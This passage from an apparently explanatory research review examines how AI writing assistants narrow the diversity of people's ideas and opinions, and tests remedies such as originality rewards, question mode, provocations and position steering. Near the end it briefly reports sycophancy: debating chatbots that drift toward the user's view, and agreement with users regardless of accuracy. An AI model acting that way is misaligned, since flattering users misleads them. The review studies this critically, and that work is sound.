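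The results for stories point in the same direction but are much less certain. The reduction was between 29% and 43% under three of the general-purpose models, with very wide intervals. The story trial was half the size, and all its writers first spent up to five minutes outlining a story without AI. This may have reduced the effect of the reward, although stories written with AI were still more alike than unaided ones under the quality rule.

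### What writers did differently

Writers still used the AI under the originality rule. In the pitch trial, 83% of people with access asked for at least one complete draft, and the first drafts were about equally alike under the two rules. But people under the originality rule then kept less of the AI's wording. A median of 67% of the three-word sequences in their final pitches came from the AI and not from the writer's own requests, compared with 87% under the quality rule.

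Better prompting seems to have mattered less. In the story trial, people under the originality rule spent up to 50% longer writing requests, without a matching gain in diversity. In the pitch trial, they put little extra effort into requests but produced much more varied pitches. Most of the gain therefore probably came from their own editing. This fits the finding in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* that finer-grained interaction between people and AI helps preserve diversity.

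Under the originality rule, pitches that kept less AI text than the median were generally about as diverse as unaided ones, while those that kept more were less diverse. People chose how much to keep, so this comparison can't prove that keeping less caused the difference. People with more experience of writing with AI tended to keep more, so they don't seem to learn to avoid the common version through practice.

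The originality rule modestly lowered the pitches' technical quality, which GPT-6-Luna scored using the same criteria participants had seen under the quality rule. Pitches under the originality rule were still more varied when the researchers compared only pitches with equal scores, so worse writing doesn't fully explain the greater diversity. The criteria covered clarity, accuracy and organization but excluded persuasiveness, so we don't know whether the more original pitches would have sold more cameras.

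### Information, control or reward

Rewarding originality has the strongest evidence, because only the incentive trials measured the diversity of what a group of people wrote. The reward also worked without a map or a slider. Many writers rewarded for originality described adding their own voice even though they never saw one another's drafts, which suggests they already suspected that the AI's version was generic. This supports the effort account of homogenization, in which people accept common suggestions because they gain nothing by rewriting them.

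The groups differed in their instructions as well as their payment rule. For stories, the originality instructions told writers to imagine a competition with thousands of entries, to stand out and to be as creative as possible, while the quality instructions described a class assignment. The instructions alone might have produced some of the effect. If so, teachers and employers could get some of the benefit by asking for originality, which is cheaper than paying for it.

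College applicants have far more to gain from standing out than a small bonus, but the ideas in their essays still became less distinct after ChatGPT's release. They might have converged even more without that incentive, so this doesn't contradict the trials. But it suggests that wanting to be different may not be enough when people can't see what others are writing. An applicant may choose a story she believes is unusual without knowing that hundreds of others chose it too. Seeing which ideas are common may therefore help most when people already have a reason to use that information. Researchers could test this by giving some writers a map of common ideas, some a reward for being different, some both and some neither.

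A slider can make a less common draft easier to get, but someone with no reason to differ may leave it at zero. Only three of Khan and Wester's 16 participants said they would set it to the maximum, and most wanted to adjust it to the task.

Rewarding difference on political and moral questions could do harm, because people might argue for positions they don't hold in order to stand out. Showing users which ideas are common is safer. For example, an assistant could tell a user that most of its answers on rent control give the same three arguments, then let her decide whether those arguments are good.

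## Asking questions and raising objections instead of supplying answers

A map of common ideas shows a user what to avoid but doesn't help her think of anything else. An assistant in question mode is meant to help her find other ideas without giving her one to copy. It mainly asks questions and leaves the answers to her. Because people know different things, the same question can lead them to different ideas.

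Two people looking for new uses for car parts might both propose a rain sensor that closes the windows of a house. A chatbot asked to improve the idea would probably give them similar paragraphs about smart homes. If it were set to ask questions instead, it might explain that the sensor shines infrared light at the glass and measures how much comes back, then ask how this could lead to a new version of the idea. A gardener might think of detecting condensation in a greenhouse, and a diver of a mask that warns her before it fogs up.

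The result therefore depends on what the user knows. Someone who has never thought about rent control will have little to say when an assistant asks who gains from it, and may ask for the answer. Questions also contain ideas. "Who gains from rent control?" leaves nearly everything to the user, but "Have you considered rent control's effect on the supply of housing?" contains an argument, so if a million people get that question, many of them will write about supply.

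### Questions, suggestions and rewriting

In *Partnering with Generative AI*, Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026) compared question mode with three other ways of using GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model that newer models have since surpassed. They asked 486 people in the United Kingdom to suggest new uses for car features such as cameras, brakes, lights and speakers. One group worked without AI, and a second could chat freely with GPT-4.1 and paste in its text.

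People in the other three groups first wrote their own idea. In the rewriting group, the idea could have at most ten words. GPT-4.1 expanded it to up to 40 words, and the person could then edit the result. People in the suggestion group received three suggestions for making their idea more novel, then three for making it more useful, and revised the idea themselves.

In question mode, GPT-4.1 first gave the person a fact about a car feature and asked for a new version of their idea. It then offered an analogy from another field and asked for another version. The person chose the "most unique and creative" of the three versions, and GPT-4.1 asked about details such as who would use it and what problem it would solve. One participant first proposed using car cameras for video calls. After GPT-4.1 pointed out that such cameras can work in low light and infrared, the participant proposed using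 them to detect threats and improve personal security instead.

Four people who worked on innovation at a car manufacturer rated each idea's originality and usefulness. The researchers averaged these ratings into a quality score and measured the diversity of each group's pool of ideas by centroid distance. Participants rated how much the idea felt like their own and how much mental work the task took.

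| Condition | Diversity | Quality (1–7) | Ownership (1–7) | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question mode | 0.379 | 2.96 | 5.71 | 60 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 0.378 | 2.70 | 4.99 | 50 |
| No AI | 0.343 | 2.68 | 6.11 | 57 |
| Suggestions | 0.333 | 2.78 | 5.24 | 58 |
| Rewriting | 0.309 | 3.11 | 5.03 | 41 |

Rewriting produced the usual pattern of better ideas in a less diverse pool. Question mode produced a much more diverse pool than rewriting (d = 0.76, p < 0.001), and its ideas were still better than those of people without AI (d = 0.36, p = 0.020). Rewriting improved quality somewhat more (d = 0.55). Suggestions and the ordinary chatbot did not improve quality significantly. All the scores were low, since 3 on this scale means "low".

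Question mode took more mental work than rewriting (d = 0.86) or the ordinary chatbot (d = 0.45), but about as much as working without AI. People who used it also felt more ownership of their ideas than people who used rewriting or the ordinary chatbot, though less than people who worked without AI.

Maier and colleagues read 20 conversations from each AI condition to see what people had contributed. In the rewriting group, 90% accepted GPT-4.1's version without adding anything. Most people in the suggestion group added nothing, or only details that GPT-4.1 had already proposed. In the question group, 60% added substantial details of their own, and 40% went further and developed a new element of the idea.

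### A second experiment with different results

Maier and colleagues then asked 640 people for products that British university students might buy for less than £40. This time, in every condition where people wrote a first idea, it could be up to 15 words long. They also added a two-round version of rewriting, in which people chose among GPT-4.1's ideas and could edit them.

The table compares the diversity of the pools in the two experiments. Each number is how many standard deviations a condition scored above one-step rewriting, calculated from the reported effect sizes and averages.

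| Condition | Car features | Student products |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting in one step | 0 | 0 |
| Rewriting in two rounds | not tested | 0.25 |
| No AI | 0.37 | not reported |
| Question mode | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Suggestions | 0.27 | 1.04 |

Question mode again produced a more diverse pool than one-step rewriting (p = 0.006), but the advantage was half as large. It had no clear advantage over two-round rewriting (d = 0.14, p = 0.400), and its pool was less diverse than the ordinary chatbot's (d = −0.48). The paper gives p = 0.999 for the chatbot comparison because the test was only for whether question mode was more diverse. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.001, before any correction for multiple comparisons, which is good evidence that question mode did worse.

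Suggestions led to the second-least diverse pool of ideas in the first experiment and the most diverse in the second. Maier and colleagues propose that inventing a product makes people look for a real need, so people treat suggestions as inspiration instead of copying them. This explanation may be right, but the researchers offered it after seeing the result. Until someone tests it, a designer can't predict from these experiments whether suggestions will narrow or widen the pool on a new task.

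Maier and colleagues report that their second experiment replicated all the key findings. Question mode (d = 0.49) and one-step rewriting (d = 0.50) again improved quality, and the difference in diversity between them also held. But suggestions and the ordinary chatbot, which had the most diverse pools, again brought no significant improvement in quality. The researchers think some chatbot users may have submitted ideas that didn't quite fit the task, which would inflate the diversity score. Students said they were slightly more likely to buy the products from question mode (2.51 out of 7) than those from one-step rewriting (2.24) or from people working without AI (2.34).

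### Whether the questions made the difference

Maier and colleagues conclude that questions broaden a pool of ideas because they keep people actively involved. However, people in question mode also received facts and analogies, wrote two more versions of their idea, and were told to pick the most unusual one. That last instruction may matter a lot, since the pitches in Jo and Raghavan's study became more varied when writers believed that originality would earn them a bonus. An experiment could separate these effects by giving one group questions without facts or analogies, and having another group write three versions without AI and choose the most unusual.

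The facts can also lead people to similar ideas. Many people besides the participant with the video calls associate infrared vision with security, and two of the three rewritten ideas printed in the paper are about surveillance or home security.

People in both groups started with their own idea, so that alone can't explain why question mode produced more diversity than rewriting. But in the first experiment, only the rewriting group had to fit the idea into ten words, so GPT-4.1 had little of the person's thinking to preserve and had to invent the rest. Question mode's advantage fell from 0.76 to 0.39 standard deviations when everyone had the same limit, although the task had also changed.

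The paper's claim that question mode made people's ideas more diverse than they were at the start is weaker still. The first ideas in question mode were on average 0.366 from their own centre, and the final ideas were about 0.433 from that same centre. This increase of 0.067 is significant, but as with Khan and Wester's slider, ideas can move away from the usual ones without moving away from one another. The final ideas were 0.379 from their own centre, so the diversity of the pool rose by just 0.013.

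Most of the movement was therefore in a shared direction, perhaps because everyone answered similar questions. The paper prints three final ideas from question mode, and all three specify who would use the invention or where.

The same figures help explain why question mode produced a more diverse pool of ideas than people produced without AI. The final pools differed in diversity by 0.036, but the first ideas in question mode were already 0.023 more diverse than the unaided group's final ideas. So nearly two thirds of the difference existed before participants received any questions from GPT-4.1.

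For rewriting, the before-and-after comparison exaggerates the loss of diversity. The ten-word ideas scored 0.498 before GPT-4.1 saw them, much higher than the first ideas in question mode. The researchers assigned people to groups at random, so the word limit probably caused this difference, and some of the later fall in diversity probably came from the texts getting longer.

Together, the experiments give good evidence that questions homogenize people's ideas less than one-step rewriting does, with a similar gain in quality. They don't show that questions make a pool of ideas more diverse than it would be without AI, because the second experiment doesn't report the diversity of unaided ideas.

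### Objections beside the AI's suggestions

An assistant can also question its own suggestions as it gives them. It can do this with provocations, which are short objections, risks or alternatives shown beside its output to prompt the user to reconsider it. *It makes you think* (Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) tested provocations on shortlisting, in which people pick the best few items from a long list.

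Their software used a language model to propose criteria for ranking the items, each on its own card. One criterion for ranking charities that had applied for grants was how specific their proposals were. A warning in a yellow box on the card said that a detailed proposal doesn't guarantee success. In the paper's example, a grant officer reads this and wonders how the charities have performed. Her data doesn't show this, so she plans to contact them.

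Twenty-four people took part, nearly all of them experienced spreadsheet users, and half of them saw provocations. In each half, six people shortlisted grants that would help children and six chose bad films for a family film night. Everyone with the same task started with the same AI-written criteria, and those in the provocation group saw the same objections to those criteria.

Drosos and colleagues measured how much people's shortlists overlapped, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). For charities, the median overlap was 0.30 with provocations and 0.47 without. For films, it was 0.55 with provocations and 0.77 without. The shortlists overlapped much less with provocations in both cases, but neither difference is statistically significant. With only six people per group, one unusual list can change the median a lot, because it enters into five of the fifteen pairwise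 comparisons. They estimate that a study would need about 52 people to detect even large effects reliably.

The evidence that provocations improved critical thinking comes mainly from what participants said as they worked. One realized that a new charity may not have had time to build a record. Another thought about what box-office takings measure and gave them less weight. But the researchers took their examples only from people who saw provocations, and those people did not differ significantly from people who saw none in how often they commented on the task or changed something.

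People who saw provocations also rated their own reflection slightly lower, but not significantly. They were less likely to say they had considered that the AI might be wrong (3.08 out of 5, versus 4.08 in the other group; p = 0.039). Because the survey had so many questions, this difference could be a coincidence. But users may have assumed that a tool with its own warnings had already done the checking for them.

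Some provocations were close to suggestions. One proposed adding words such as "school" to the search for charities that help children. Everyone who follows that advice makes the same change, whereas the warning about detailed proposals leaves the next step open. The provocations that are easiest to act on may therefore do the least to preserve diversity. People may still prefer them, since one participant said he would probably ignore any he couldn't act on.

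### Arguing against the user

On political and moral questions, an assistant could go further and play devil's advocate, arguing against whatever the user believes. This would probably broaden her individual range, but it might also make different users' views more alike. In the toy model from the first section, each reader moves a fraction *w* of the way toward the position of the answer. A devil's advocate takes the position opposite to the reader's own, so

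new view = (1 − *w*) × old view + *w* × (−old view) = (1 − 2*w*) × old view

With *w* = 0.25, readers who start at −8 and 6 end up at −4 and 3, so the gap between them shrinks from 14 to 7. A neutral answer shrinks it to 10.5. In this model, a devil's advocate that persuades people narrows the gap twice as much as a neutral answer does.

People who resist an assistant's objections may think of new reasons for their old view, and two people defending the same position might think of different reasons. A test of an assistant that raises objections should therefore measure the variety in people's reasons as well as in their positions.

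*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) summarizes several related designs. One protects users' independence by requiring them to commit to a position before they see the AI's counterarguments. Another is a chatbot that asks Socratic-style questions about the user's thinking instead of giving direct answers. In a test with simulated students rather than real ones, the students learned more with it than with a typical chatbot. A third design adds occasional prompts to AI search that ask people to reflect on their own thinking. People explored more topics and asked more critical questions with the prompts than without them, which is evidence that the prompts widened the range of individuals' thinking. The results the paper reports for these designs don't show whether different users' ideas became more or less alike.

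The paper also describes an experiment on opinions about topics such as self-driving cars and violent video games. Several AI agents with distinct stances changed people's opinions more than a single agent did, especially among younger and less educated people. So adding opposing voices may still change people's own views.

An assistant can also write the objections into the user's text, but then the user doesn't have to answer them. Inoshita and colleagues had GPT-5 mini rewrite 1,375 student essays under three instructions, one of which asked for counterarguments and rebuttals. Variation in how the essays connected their points fell by 70–78%, but variation in how far they considered multiple perspectives rose. Specific instructions also made the depth of argument more varied. These results come from GPT-5's scores for the structure of each essay, so essays with varied scores could still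 raise the same objections.

### Coaching, and what remains when the AI is gone

One hope is that people will think better on their own after using an assistant that coaches instead of answering. *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 460 people from the United States and the United Kingdom, who listed creative uses for everyday objects. For each of the first three objects, one group saw seven ideas from GPT-4o. Another saw seven strategies based on SCAMPER, a checklist of techniques such as substituting, combining or adapting parts of a thing. A third group had no help. After playing a computer game for a minute, everyone listed uses for a new object without AI.

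While the AI was helping, the groups' ideas did not differ significantly in originality. On the last object, people who had seen strategies gave less original ideas than those who had worked without AI throughout (p = 0.009), and the ideas on each person's list were more alike (p = 0.017). People who had seen ready-made ideas did not differ significantly from the unaided group on either measure.

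The researchers also compared ideas from different people. While people had the AI's help, the three groups' pools of ideas were about equally diverse, even though one group was looking at ideas written by GPT-4o. Each person in that group saw a random seven of twenty ideas for each object, and many preferred to write their own. On the last object, however, the strategy group's pool was less diverse than the others. This result is less certain than those for individuals because Kumar and colleagues estimated pool diversity from 150 random draws of seven ideas, and more draws can make such an estimate look more precise without adding any participants.

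A plausible explanation is that people became fixated on a method instead of an example. After practising combining a shoe with another object, someone may try the same thing with a bottle, and so may everyone else who saw that strategy. The strategy group's ideas for the last object were somewhat closer to their own earlier ideas, which hints at this, though the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.052).

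Coaching had a similar drawback in a second experiment, in which 640 people looked for a word that links three others, such as "book" for "shelf", "log" and "worm". Some people saw GPT-4o's answer, others saw words related to each of the three and advice on making connections, and a third group had no help. When everyone later worked alone, the coached group's success rate was 10.6 percentage points lower than the unaided group's (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 18.6). People who had seen answers did about as well as the unaided group.

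These results suggest caution about coaching, but they don't directly test question mode. The strategies and related words were fixed lists. GPT-4o didn't ask participants about their own ideas or respond to anything they wrote, and participants had only a few minutes to learn from it. A coach without these limits might do better, but it would have to avoid teaching everyone the same method.

People's ideas may also remain more alike a month after they stop using an ordinary chatbot. In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) followed 61 university students, 31 of whom used ChatGPT with GPT-4 for creative tasks on five consecutive days. Before anyone used it on the first day, the two groups' ideas were about equally alike, with average similarities of 0.35 and 0.36. Thirty days after the experiment, the students listed uses for a sponge without AI, and the average similarity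 was 0.39 among former ChatGPT users and 0.33 among the others (p ≤ 0.001). The ChatGPT users had lost most of their advantage in creativity as soon as they lost access to it.

That is a striking result for five days of use, but the group was small and the test after thirty days used only one object. The preprint's text also reports no difference in novelty between the groups on that test, while one of its tables shows significantly higher novelty for the former ChatGPT users. The students may also have kept ChatGPT's way of phrasing an answer rather than its ideas.

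De Rooij and Biskjaer's meta-analysis suggests the same, though *Doom Researching* (2026) quotes them as saying only that the effect "may persist". *Doom Researching* also describes an analysis of real-world use of GPT models, which found sudden and lasting drops in diversity after new versions came out, but increases in some other periods. Such data can't show what happens to people who stop using AI.

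Maier and colleagues did not test people again after taking question mode away. People who spend weeks answering questions about their own ideas might learn to ask such questions themselves, but they might also all learn the same few questions, as Kumar and colleagues' participants seem to have done with strategies.

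## Steering the assistant toward the user's own prior position

Question mode leaves the user to answer for herself, which is more work than having an assistant write the answer. With position steering, the assistant does the writing, but the text reflects the view the user already held or stated. If a user who opposes rent control wants help with a letter to her city council, the assistant drafts one against it, while her neighbour who supports rent control gets one in favour. Their letters would probably have had much more in common if both had started from the same neutral answer.

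### Steering, flattery and factual error

Position steering is easy to confuse with sycophancy, which *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues) describes as a tendency to agree with users whether or not what they say is accurate or appropriate. An assistant that drafts the letter against rent control puts the user's view into words without telling her that she is right. If she then asks whether her argument has a weak point, a well-steered assistant should name it and leave the decision to her, rather than praise the argument as a sycophantic one would.

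Steering should not extend to facts either. If the user believes that rents in her city doubled last year when they rose by 8%, the letter should give the right figure whichever side it takes. Some claims involve both facts and values. Whether rent control reduces the supply of housing is partly a question for economists, but how much that matters compared with protecting existing tenants depends on what people value. An assistant can report the evidence on supply in the same way to everyone, then weigh it in the letter according to the user's priorities.

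Developers could also steer an assistant with a profile of the user that includes details such as her age, job, religion and political party. The assistant would still have to guess her view on an issue such as rent control, and it might guess wrong. People with similar profiles would also get similar text, even if they disagree.

### What steering could preserve and what it could cost

The toy model from the first section, in which each reader moves a fraction *w* of the way toward the answer, shows why steering might keep people's views apart. If the answer takes the reader's own position, he has nowhere to move:

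new view = (1 − *w*) × old view + *w* × old view = old view

The table compares steered answers with the neutral and opposing ones from earlier sections, again for readers who start at −8 and 6 with *w* = 0.25.

| Position of the answer | First reader ends at | Second reader ends at | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | −6 | 4.5 | 10.5 |
| Opposite to each reader's view | −4 | 3 | 7 |
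| Same as each reader's view | −8 | 6 | 14 |
| Each reader's view, half as strong again | −9 | 6.75 | 15.75 |

The last row shows what can go wrong if an assistant matches the user's side but not the strength of her view. Someone with mild doubts about rent control may ask for help and receive a forceful attack on it. If she adopts even part of that tone, steering has made her view more extreme instead of preserving it.

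Steering can narrow the range of views each user sees. On rent control, a steered answer may show a user only her own position, when a neutral one might have shown her three she had never considered. If every resident of a town got steered answers, their letters to the council could still contain every view people there hold, even if no resident had read an argument for any view but their own.

Steering the assistant toward a user's position can also fail to preserve the variety of people's reasons. If the assistant has only each user's position for or against rent control, a million users' letters on the subject may be variations on just two, because the model supplies the arguments, as GPT-4o supplied the explanations in Dong and Yakura's experiment. The assistant therefore needs each user's reasons as well as their position.

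### Why people accept text near the average

Giving those reasons takes effort, and the user may decide it isn't worth it. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) models this decision mathematically. It represents each user's preference for how a task should turn out as a point on a line, for example how left- or right-wing a journalist wants an AI-assisted news article to be. Preferences across the population follow a bell curve. The assistant has learned this curve but has no information about where a particular user falls on it.

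She can tell the assistant through longer prompts, examples, corrections and edits. All of this together makes up her signal, which is never perfectly precise. The assistant then produces the output that is most likely to be close to what she wants:

output = *k* × user's signal + (1 − *k*) × average preference

The weight *k* lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the signal's precision. If she tells the assistant nothing, *k* is 0 and she gets the average preference, which Castro and colleagues call the default output.

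The user chooses how precise to be by trading fidelity (how closely the output matches her preference) against effort. She minimizes

expected squared distance from her preference + *λ* × information shared

where *λ* is the cost of communicating with the assistant. When the assistant's picture of the population is accurate, the amount of information shared works out at ½ × ln(1 / (1 − *k*)). A weight of 0.5 therefore costs 0.35*λ*, a weight of 0.9 costs 1.15*λ*, and a weight of 0.99 costs 2.30*λ*. A perfect match would require infinite information, so nobody gets one from the assistant. The user can also do the task without AI, at a fixed cost, and get exactly what she wants.

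The next table shows what users do if *λ* is 1, a value that Castro and colleagues use in their illustrations. The figures are calculated from their equations, and distances are in standard deviations.

| User's distance from the average | Weight on her signal (*k*) | Expected output's distance from the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 1.57 |
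| 3 | 0.85 | 2.56 |

Everyone within about 0.87 standard deviations of the average, or 61% of users, accepts the default. Beyond that, the more unusual people's preferences are, the more they explain them. At the far extremes, people do the task without AI because explaining takes more effort than it is worth. Castro and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally, and that the people whose output ends up furthest from what they wanted are those just inside the limit for accepting the default. Someone 0.8 standard deviations out wants something different from the default, but it is good enough that she doesn't bother to correct it.

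To see the effect on a whole population, suppose for simplicity that the assistant gives half weight to every user's signal, whatever her preference. If the average preference is 0, users at −2 and +2 get outputs near −1 and +1. Every expected output is half as far from the average as the user's preference. Because variance depends on squared distance, the variance of expected outputs is a quarter of the variance of preferences.

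The variance of the actual outputs falls only to a half, because imprecise signals scatter them. This scatter comes from misunderstanding, not from differences in what people want, so a researcher who measured only the diversity of the finished texts would overestimate how much of the variety in people's preferences had survived.

In the full theory, where users choose how much to explain, Castro and colleagues prove that if everyone uses the assistant, outputs always vary less than users' preferences. The loss of variety grows as communication takes more effort and disappears as that effort approaches zero. This happens even though the assistant is unbiased and makes the best possible guess, and users understand it perfectly.

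The same pull toward the assistant's default spreads any bias in that default. Suppose the default lies slightly to the right of the average preference. Users who accept it take on the whole bias, and those who explain their own preferences correct only part of it. A small bias barely changes how well the assistant serves the population as a whole, because gains for users on the right nearly offset losses for users on the left. A developer who relied on user satisfaction could miss the bias.

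Castro and colleagues propose three remedies: making it easier for users to communicate their preferences, preserving people's ability to work without AI, and training models on writing by people with unusual preferences. They tested the training remedy in simulations where each new assistant learned from the previous one's outputs, so the narrowing built up. When they added writing from 1% of the population, all with highly unusual preferences, the variance of outputs stayed at 0.57, compared with a variance of 1 in people's own preferences. Adding fifty times as much writing from people near the average left it at 0.05.

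Position steering makes it easier for users to communicate their views to an assistant. An assistant that remembers a user's views spares her from explaining them each time, so she no longer has to choose between making that effort and accepting a default that doesn't fit. Castro and colleagues list custom instructions and personalization among the tools that could make communication easier. In their simulations, easier communication preserved more diversity when it helped the most unusual users most.

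The theory assumes that users know what they want and never change their minds, so it counts any difference between the output and a user's preference as a loss. It does not account for a user who reads an argument that is new to her and decides it is right, which is a serious limitation for political questions. The theory therefore makes a much stronger case for steering text that the assistant writes on a user's behalf than for steering the answers she reads to make up her mind.

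It fits the finding that essays on money and happiness were more often neutral when people had the AI write much of them. But that finding doesn't show what the writers believed afterward.

### Models that can voice more than one view

Steering works only if the model can express the user's view faithfully. *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) calls this ability steerable pluralism and distinguishes it from two other ways a model can represent many views. An Overton-pluralistic model, named after the Overton window, the range of opinions a society considers acceptable, gives all the reasonable answers to a question. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as people in a given population would. A steerably pluralistic model takes a stated perspective, such as a philosophical school or a set of values, and gives an answer that follows from it.

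If 60% of a city's residents support rent control, the Overton-pluralistic model gives every resident the same survey of the debate, much like a neutral answer. The distributionally pluralistic model supports rent control in 60% of its replies, so its answers vary across users. But because it doesn't know who holds which view, 48% of residents would get an answer that opposes their own. Of the three models, only the steerable one matches its answer to each resident's view.

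Sorensen and colleagues argue that a model trained so firmly toward one set of values that it can't follow others is of little use to people who don't share those values. They cite research in which many language models leaned toward the views of people who are male, white, American, liberal and wealthy. They also see two difficulties with steering. The first is that somebody has to decide which perspectives the assistant may adopt, and any such decision is partly arbitrary. Few people would want it to write hate speech on request, so some limit is needed. The second is that broad labels can turn people into stereotypes. A user who calls herself a conservative may get a standard argument about free markets when she objects to rent control because her landlord stopped doing repairs.

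Training can also weaken a model's ability to take on a perspective at all. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) studied this in GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it to give answers they prefer, a stage called post-training. The researchers used questions about everyday decisions with two possible actions, each reflecting one end of a cultural scale, such as individualism versus collectivism. They trained copies of each model toward one end of each of six scales, then tested them on new questions.

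The models soon chose the trained view by default on nearly all the new questions. With further training, they also became worse at giving the opposing answer when the researchers described the opposing view and told them to follow it. When they failed, they gave the trained answer whichever view they had been told to take. The same happened on questions about work and family, which the researchers had left out of the training. When the models answered in their own words instead of choosing between two options, their ability to follow the opposing view lasted longer but eventually declined too.

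Dierking and colleagues tested whether the models could no longer identify the answer that fitted the opposing view, or could identify it but didn't give it. When asked only to identify the matching answer, the models declined at about the same rate as they had in giving it on request. Most failures to follow an instruction occurred on questions where the model could no longer recognize the matching answer. After a small amount of extra training in recognition alone, the Llama-3.1 copies' ability to follow either view on request rose from near zero to over 90%, while they largely kept the trained view as their default. The recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, so some of this recovery may have come from practice on a closely related task.

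Training can turn a slight preference among the people who rate a model's answers into a default view that the model gives nearly every time. If every answer from one perspective earns at least *Δ* more reward than every answer from the other, the standard theory predicts that training will multiply the odds of the favoured perspective by at least exp(*βΔ*), where *β* is how strongly training optimises for reward. If the two perspectives start out equally likely, *βΔ* = 3 is enough to put the favoured one in about 95% of answers.

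Developers normally train a model toward many goals at once, and Dierking and colleagues say their experiments are not meant to describe the models companies release. But the experiments show that a developer can't assume a model with a neutral or one-sided default has kept its ability to argue the other views. Anyone building a steered assistant needs to test whether it can argue each position well, especially those its training discouraged.

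### Steering what people say to one another

The human experiments on steering so far measure quite different outcomes. In the one closest to the letter on rent control, *AI-Mediated Communication Reshapes Social Structure in Opinion-Diverse Groups* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2025), an assistant suggested messages for people to send to one another. The study recruited 557 people for 60 online sessions of 6 to 15 people each. In each session, participants split into groups of two to four and discussed a controversial political topic for three minutes. Everyone could then stay, join another group or start a new one. They did this four times.

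In a third of the sessions, people wrote all their own messages. In another third, GPT-4o suggested messages that helped each person express her own position ("individual assistance"). In the rest, its suggestions took account of her position and those of the others in her group, and aimed at mutual understanding ("relational assistance"). Both kinds of suggestion started from the user's own view, so the study compared two forms of position steering.

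The main measure was how strongly people grouped themselves by opinion, on a scale from −1 to 1. With relational assistance, it fell by an average of 0.135, a significant difference from the sessions without AI (p = 0.004), so people ended up in more mixed groups. With individual assistance, the change did not differ significantly from the change without AI (p = 0.608).

The paper's abstract nevertheless reports "greater stance-based clustering" with individual assistance. This claim rests on a different measure, the average distance between the opinions of different groups, which grew more than it did without AI (p = 0.004). People in these sessions tended to gather in one large group while a few drifted away. A few people with unusual views in a small group could increase the distance between groups without much affecting the overall tendency to sort by opinion. The result therefore does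 not establish that helping people say what they think divides them into camps.

The difference between the two forms of assistance may have come as much from tone as from position. Relational suggestions were friendlier, and people who received them sent more positive messages even when they wrote the messages themselves. Individual assistance mainly made people send more messages. In the statistical analysis, high message volume was associated with more sorting by opinion unless the messages were also positive. Testing individual assistance with the same friendly tone would show whether suggestions also need to incorporate other people's views.

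Only 6.4% of participants changed their stated position during a session, so the experiment shows who chose to talk to whom, but not whether views converged. Participants also readily let the assistant speak for them. GPT-4o wrote 45% of the messages in the individual condition and 37% in the relational one, and participants sent 96.3% of the suggestions they used unedited. If the suggestions had slightly misstated their views, most of the errors would have entered the discussion.

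### Hearing one's own view from an assistant

A steered answer can also affect the person who reads it. *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) came close to testing this with 527 Republicans and Democrats in the United States. In the study, 469 people argued with GPT-5.1 about postal voting, federal health policy, trade unions or oil and gas drilling, and the other 58 wrote an essay alone. The researchers told some people to argue for their own view, while GPT-5.1 took the other side. They told others to argue against their own view, so GPT-5.1 defended the position they actually held.

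People moved further toward the other side when GPT-5.1 opposed their view than when it defended it (d = 0.20, p = 0.021). Participants dealt with both sides in either condition, because they had to argue whichever side the AI did not. Zhu and colleagues had expected the opposite result for feelings toward the other side, since classroom research suggests that finding arguments against one's own view opens one's mind. They attribute the result to participants no longer reconsidering their position once they saw a seemingly knowledgeable chatbot defend it so well.

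Comparisons with people who wrote an essay alone support this. Among people who argued for their own side, those who faced an AI opponent changed their position more than those who wrote alone (d = 0.43, p = 0.017). Among people who argued against their own side, the AI did not clearly change their position, but those who heard it defend their real view reported understanding the other side less well than those who wrote alone (d = 0.53, p = 0.024). This lower reported understanding is the most direct evidence that hearing one's own view from an assistant can narrow a person's range of ideas.

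This result rests on few people because the 58 essay writers were split between two tasks, and about 17% of those asked to argue against their own view didn't do so. The effect may also not last. In an unplanned analysis, people who had argued against their own view became slightly better at taking other perspectives in general over the following two weeks (d = 0.17), but a third of all participants had dropped out by then.

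The results also suggest that opposing assistants make views more alike, as in the toy model, although Zhu and colleagues reported how far people moved, not how widely their final views were spread. They regard the movement as a benefit because they aimed to reduce polarization. The same movement could mean that people had become less hostile and more thoughtful, or that they had all absorbed one chatbot's arguments.

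### Assistants that drift toward the user

An assistant that starts by opposing a user's view may not keep opposing it. Jiang, Guo and colleagues had people in the United States each debate one of 50 controversial topics from daily life with a GPT-4o chatbot set to oppose their view. (This is a different team from the one that compared 25 models' answers to open-ended requests.) Some of the 266 participants talked to a standard chatbot and some to a personalized one, while a control group read a fixed statement of the opposing view and could search the web. The personalized chatbot had information about the user's background and opinions, but it still argued against the user's view, so this was not position steering.

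On a five-point scale, participants' opinions changed by an average of 0.75 in the control group, 0.87 with the standard chatbot and 0.93 with the personalized one. Neither chatbot differed significantly from the control (p = 0.484 and p = 0.337). Jiang and colleagues conclude that personalization amplified shifts in opinion on both sides, but for the human participants that conclusion rests on a difference of about 0.06 between two nonsignificant effects. The scores also counted movement in either direction, so even a clear difference wouldn't show whether people's views had become more alike.

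The chatbots moved much more. By the end of the debate, the standard one had shifted by 1.20 points and the personalized one by 1.46, mostly toward the user. They usually kept their side of the argument but ended closer to the middle. The researchers measured this by having GPT-4o rate its agreement with the statement after the conversation, so part of the change might reflect how the model rates a transcript rather than how it would argue next. Participants rated the two chatbots as about equally prone to flattery (p = 0.624).

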